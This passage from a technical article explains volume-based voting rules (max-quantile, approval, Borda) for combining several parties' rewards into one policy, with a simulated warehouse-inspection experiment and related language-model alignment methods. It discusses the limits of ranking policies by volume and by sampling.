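The centroid does not depend on the parties' preferences. In the drain-cleaner example, it gives all five responses equally often and ranks at 48% for one group and 51% for the other. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the highest q that any policy achieves, a method they call the max-quantile rule. For each trial value of q, they compute the average reward each party needs to reach that rank, then use a linear program to check whether one policy can meet all these minimums. They raise q if one can and lower it otherwise. In the example,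 the search ends at a mixture of 83% C and 17% A, with a rank of 77% for both groups.

### Approval voting and the Borda rule

In *approval voting*, each party approves every policy with a rank of at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. If α is at most 1/e, the quantile result guarantees a policy that everyone approves. At α = 1, each party approves only its own best policies, which is *plurality voting*. The *Borda rule* picks the policy with the highest sum of ranks. The table compares these rules with an equally weighted sum of the original rewards.

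| Rule | Policy | Average rewards | Rank, helpfulness group | Rank, safety group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 83% C, 17% A | (0.667, 0.583) | 77% | 77% |
| Approval at 75%, ties broken by total reward | 85% C, 15% A | (0.659, 0.596) | 75% | 79% |
| Borda | 91% C, 9% A | (0.637, 0.635) | 69% | 86% |
| Equally weighted sum | C | (0.600, 0.700) | 59% | 94% |

Finding the plurality winner can be very hard. Suppose every prompt is a dispute between two parties that want different replies. A policy is best for a party only if that party wins all its disputes, so two parties with a dispute between them can't both vote for the same policy. The winner's voters are therefore the largest set of parties with no disputes among them, and finding such a set is a well-known hard problem called maximum independent set. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm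 can always find a policy with at least a fraction 1/n^(1/2 − ε) of the highest possible number of votes, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. They also prove that approval voting is NP-hard for α above 7/8, even if all rewards are 0 or 1. They leave the complexity of the Borda rule open.

These results concern the worst case, and integer programming can still solve problems of moderate size. For approval voting, the program has one yes-or-no variable per party, which can be yes only if the policy gives that party the average reward needed for rank α. The solver maximizes the number of yeses. For the Borda rule, the program divides each party's reward range into small steps and uses one variable per step. When every party's reward is above the level most common among random policies, ranks rise more and more slowly as reward increases, so ordinary convex optimization is enough. The max-quantile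 policy is also a reasonable substitute, because a policy that gives every party a rank of at least q achieves at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who monitors five warehouses. Each warehouse is in a normal, risky or incident stage, so the simulation has 243 states. At each step the inspector can visit one warehouse, returning it to normal, or visit none. An unvisited warehouse moves to the next worse stage with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8.

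Each party, or agent, cares about certain warehouses. For an incident in one of them, the agent loses 100 to 250 points, multiplied by a personal scale. It also loses 1 point for every visit. The study varied the scales from 0.25 up to the number of agents, so with five agents, the same incident could count 20 times as much for one agent as for another.

The study estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies and averaged its results over ten instances. It expressed each agent's reward on a scale from 0, for the agent's worst policy, to 1, for its best. The *Gini index* measures inequality between these rewards, where 0 means complete equality. The first scenario has five agents who each care about a different warehouse, and the second has ten who each care about a random subset of the warehouses.

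| Rule | Gini, five agents | Nash welfare, five agents | Gini, ten agents | Nash welfare, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Approval at 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |

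The varied scales put the utilitarian and egalitarian rules at a disadvantage because both use the raw rewards. Agents with large scales dominate the utilitarian sum, and the egalitarian rule treats them as worst off because their penalties are larger numbers. Putting every agent's reward on the 0-to-1 scale before applying either rule would be a simpler remedy than measuring volumes, but the study used that scale only to report results. Applying the egalitarian rule to rescaled rewards would give the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with each agent's worst policy as its fallback, which would have been a more demanding comparison. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for removing arbitrary scales than for using volume to remove them.

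With five agents, max-quantile and Borda are practically tied among the volume-based rules, since the standard errors of their Gini indices are about 0.002. With ten agents, max-quantile produces clearly more equal outcomes, and its lower Nash welfare could be due to chance. Every rule ran in under ten minutes, after up to two hours of sampling on 20 parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues say that problems with more than thousands of agents, states and actions will need better algorithms.

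### What volume counts

Volume gives equal weight to policies that nobody would consider. For a language model, nearly all possible responses are random text. Even if responses are limited to five tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ of them, and the average reward of a random policy varies about 560 billion times less (the square root of that number) than the reward of a single response. Almost all random policies therefore score nearly the same as random text, and any policy that is even slightly better has a rank of nearly 100% for everyone. The ranks still put policies in the right order, but the differences between serious candidates would be too small to estimate.

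Volume also depends on how the options are described. Suppose the model can phrase the refusal D in nine more ways, all with the same scores. The new phrasings offer users nothing new, but the average random policy now refuses 71% of the time. The max-quantile policy moves from (0.667, 0.583) to about (0.25, 0.87) and refuses 58% of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe the same sensitivity for votes on single responses. Splitting a prompt into two equivalent prompts also changes the volumes, because a random policy then draws separate probabilities for each.

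The problem also comes up in moral philosophy. In the interview *will macaskill on normative uncertainty*, the philosopher William MacAskill defends the Borda rule for deciding between moral theories. The interviewer notes that he handles the rule's sensitivity to how people divide up the options by adding a measure over the options. The difficulty then becomes choosing the measure.

Finally, ranks don't measure how strongly people care. Suppose the safety scores stand for the risk of serious injury and the helpfulness scores for a few minutes saved. The max-quantile policy would be the same if the stakes were reversed, giving the fully unsafe answer A 17% of the time. Alamdari and colleagues accept this because a party's behaviour can reveal how it ranks policies but not the scale of its reward. That is a good reason not to trust the scales of learned rewards, but these rules also give a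 developer who knows that one group faces injury no way to use that information.

### Sampling in place of volume

A language model can supply a more sensible distribution than uniform volume. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) defines the veto core for texts using the probability of drawing them from a chosen source, such as a model's answers to a prompt. Random text then has almost no weight. New wordings of a refusal don't add to the total weight of refusals if the model still refuses equally often overall.

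The algorithm draws many texts, then repeatedly picks a random voter and removes that voter's least favorite until one text remains. If a coalition must exceed the usual threshold by 0.1 to block a text, the formula gives about 10,800 texts as the number needed to be 95% sure that no coalition can block the final one, regardless of the number of voters.

Chooi and colleagues also tried much smaller samples, with language models playing 100 people who ranked 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each rule used only 20 people and 20 statements. The score was the smallest extra margin at which no coalition of the full 100 people could block the chosen statement, so lower is better. On abortion, a rule that picks from the sample's core averaged 0.0008, compared with 0.0075 for Borda, 0.061 for a random statement and 0.087 for plurality. Borda's good result is more informative than the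 first rule's unsurprising lead, because the first rule directly targets this score. The experiment selected statements and did not train a policy.

The choice of source still affects the outcome. If the source is a policy that gives the five drain-cleaner responses equally often, C beats 40% of its responses on helpfulness and 60% on safety. If the source is the cautious model that refuses 60% of the time and otherwise answers E, C beats 100% on helpfulness and 40% on safety. A rule for equalizing ranks would then favour safety more, only because the source was already cautious.

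Developers can train on such ranks. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces a response's reward with its quantile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. This quantile stays the same under any change to the reward that preserves the order of responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also trains on quantiles. Both methods use a single reward. To reduce the amount of sampling, Wang and colleagues drew 64 responses to each training prompt and fitted two models that predict the mean and spread of the rewards for other prompts.

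Other methods put several rewards on a common scale before combining them. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) does this using the rewards' distributions under the starting model, measured once before training. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) uses quantiles within each group of sampled responses but keeps some information about the size of the gaps between scores. Both methods combine objectives rather than votes from rater groups.

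*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) also proves that fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons amounts to a Borda count over the responses in the dataset. But this count ranks single responses, and averaging those ranks can reverse a party's own ranking of policies. With the uniform source, A beats 80% of responses on helpfulness, C beats 40% and D beats none. A policy that answers A 55% of the time and D otherwise has a higher average rank than one that always answers C (0.44 against 0.40), although its average helpfulness is lower (0.55 against 0.60). Ranks based on the volume of policies never cause such a reversal.

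*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies voting theory to a distribution over texts, built one token at a time. It looks for a distribution in the *ex-ante core*, where a coalition with half the parties controls half the probability instead of half the volume. In the drain-cleaner example, each group could put its half on its favourite response and get 0.5 on its own reward. Always answering C is therefore in this core, but always answering B is not, because its safety is only 0.3. The method needs no volumes, but it counts the probability outside the coalition's control as worth zero, so the rewards need a meaningful zero.

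None of these studies applies the volume-based rules to complete language-model policies. A developer could try a finite version by collecting 100 trained models, or 100 settings of one model that takes reward weights as input, and measuring each party's average reward under each one. The developer could then use ordinary voting rules without computing volumes. The result would depend on which models the developer collected, and a pool with many cautious models would shift it toward caution, just as the extra refusals did.
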